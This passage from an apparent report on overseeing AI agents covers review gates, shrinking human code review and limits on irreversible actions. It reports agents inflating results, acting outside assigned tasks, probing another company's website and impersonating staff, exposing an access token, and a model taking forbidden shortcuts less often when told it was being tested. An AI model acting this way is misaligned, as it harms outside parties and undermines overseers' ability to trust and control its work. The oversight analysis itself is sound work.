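Reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had run hundreds of experiments and solved nearly all the technical problems without help. But they tested their best ideas on small or artificial datasets, abandoned those ideas too soon, and presented weak negative results as important findings.

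Kirgis and colleagues used a gate to try to stop agents from settling on an approach too quickly, as they had in earlier trials. Agents could not write the paper during the first 48 hours unless a second AI agent judged that they had explored enough and lifted the rule. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. A gate, like a company's spending cap, is weak if the people or systems working on the project can lift it themselves.

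In fifteen rounds of review, the AI reviewer that Kirgis and colleagues set up never recommended accepting the agents' work. It found many of the faults that the experts later criticised, including the main problems. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they did not start again, and nobody used the reviews to stop or redirect the project.

Both agents finished with more than half of their AI usage budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues then repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with almost 100 hours left. No agent exceeded its spending cap, but the research wasn't good whether the agent left money unspent or ran out early.

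The agents had to submit a paper and could not recommend abandoning the project. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may have led one agent to write up a negative result. A principal who wants to be told when a project has failed should accept a report of failure as a valid way to finish the stage.

The evidence covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Some members of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues published the expert reviews so that others could judge for themselves, and they plan to test newer models.

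GPT-5.6 Sol inflated its results in Epoch's test, but on the NeurIPS question it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding, which is encouraging. A plausible reason for the difference is that Epoch had given it a number to beat, but the instructions and software also differed, so it is hard to be sure.

Reviewers often cannot tell from a finished paper which kind of behaviour produced it. EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reports that 114 of the 135 AI-written papers in a study had integrity defects. In Epoch's test, the reviewers needed the models' working records to see why the models had repeated the runs. A principal should therefore ask for the records of every experiment as well as the final write-up.

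Ordinary office work seems to fall between software rewrites and open-ended research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. The best models scored 65% on average. That could save a lot of work, but only if checking and fixing the output takes less time than doing the task from scratch.

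### When agents finish faster than people can review

Human review takes time even when the reviewer knows exactly what to look for. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had told them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

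People reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests at the start. Later there were 310 pull requests for every original 100, and people reviewed about 211 of them. The number that no person had reviewed therefore grew about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer also approved twice as many changes without comment, while the number they commented on stayed the same.

Quality does not seem to have fallen sharply so far. At April 2026 levels of AI use, developers submitted an estimated 1.8 times as many pull requests, but only 1.4 times as many that reversed an earlier change. Reviewers left about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on comparable ones. However, developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem, and with less human review they may notice fewer problems or notice them later.

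Other data suggest that reviewers now give each line of code less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests per quarter and found that human comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. Part of the fall may be due to longer changes that need less discussion per line.

The bottleneck may also come after review. MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 that research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Slow review, slow testing or more changes per release could explain some of that gap.

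To see how limited review time affects a staged project, suppose ten agents each finish two stages a day, so 20 stages need a decision each day. One reviewer works eight hours a day and needs an hour to judge a stage properly. One stage in ten has a serious fault. A full review catches 80% of these faults, and a 24-minute review catches 40%.

| What the reviewer does | Stages decided per day | Faulty stages passed per day | Share of passed stages that are faulty |
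| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reviews 8 fully while the other agents wait | 8 | 0.16 | 2% |
| Reviews all 20 for 24 minutes each | 20 | 1.20 | 6% |
| Reviews 8 at random and passes the other 12 | 20 | 1.36 | 7% |
| Reviews the 8 riskiest, which contain 90% of the faults, and passes the rest | 20 | 0.56 | 3% |

If agents must wait for the reviewer's decision, adding more of them does not help, because the reviewer still decides only eight stages a day. Reviewing only the riskiest stages works much better than looking quickly at all of them, if the principal can tell which stages are riskiest.

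The principal might instead let agents start the next stage while they wait for a decision. The queue then grows by 12 stages a day, and after five days it contains 60, or 7.5 days of reviewing. An agent that finishes a faulty stage at that point will complete another 15 before the reviewer reviews the faulty one. If each stage costs $100, the principal will have spent $1,600 by then, instead of the $100 they intended to risk before each decision. The written cap on each stage therefore no longer limits what the principal can lose before a review.

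Automated review can help with the volume of code changes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey and interview study, found no sign that using AI for review removed developers' difficulties with the volume. The developers with the most to review may have been the most likely to use AI for it, so the survey cannot show that the tools are useless.

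AI reviewers are also improving quickly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well they found errors in economic policy research. On the part of the test with single errors, the best models found 99% of them in July 2026, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. That could free human reviewers from much of the routine checking. It would help less with the failure Kirgis and colleagues saw, where AI reviews listed the fatal flaws among many minor ones and the agents treated them all as equally important.

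### What a later gate cannot undo

Even a perfect review can come too late. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had acted outside their assigned task before anyone reviewed their work. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events that October, in which agents in another company's evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff. The agents did not get any private data.

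At a gate, the principal can refuse to pay for the next stage, but it cannot take back a message an agent has sent or a password an agent has revealed to a stranger. The harm may also fall on someone outside the contract, such as Epoch, which had not hired the agents and had no gate at which to stop them.

More frequent gates do not solve this problem by themselves. Suppose an agent takes 5,000 actions in each of ten stages, and each action has a one in 100,000 chance of doing serious, permanent harm. The chance of at least one such harm is about 5% in the first stage and 39% over the whole project. Dividing the same 50,000 actions into 20 stages leaves the total chance at 39%, unless a reviewer spots a warning sign and acts on it. If the agent's permissions block nine out of ten harmful actions, the total chance drops to about 5%.

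Sumner had to add such limits during the Bun rewrite. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing the same files began running commands that could hide or erase one another's unsaved work. He told them not to use those commands and divided the agents among four separate copies of the code. Later, some of Bun's tests could have overloaded the machine. He decided that asking the agents to be careful was not enough and set technical limits on memory and processor use, though the machine still crashed several times. These accidents did little harm because they happened on a machine set aside for the work and the old version of Bun was safe elsewhere.

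In one run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, an agent saved an access token, which works like a password, in the project's shared files. A reviewer who finds the token can cancel it but cannot undo anything that someone has already done with it.

The right limit therefore depends on whether anyone could reverse the action later.

| What the agent might do | Can a reviewer undo it later? | Limit during the stage |
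| --- | --- | --- |
| Change a separate copy of a program | Yes, by deleting the copy | Let the agent continue |
| Delete customer records | Only if there is a backup | Keep a backup that the agent cannot change |
| Expose an access token | Partly, by cancelling it | Issue tokens that expire soon and open very little |
| Contact people or probe systems outside the project | No | Block access, or require approval first |

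*Work Agents* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey of research on AI agents, treats permissions as part of the task, much as Drexler does. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions also saves reviewers' time. If a review of reversible work comes a week late, the principal may have wasted a week's work, but a review that follows an irreversible action can only help prevent the next one.

A good record at earlier gates is also a weak reason to relax these limits. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a test designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the instructions included a line saying that the test measured agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous model, Fable 5.1. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If other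 tests confirm the result, agents may behave better when they expect a review than during the rest of the stage.
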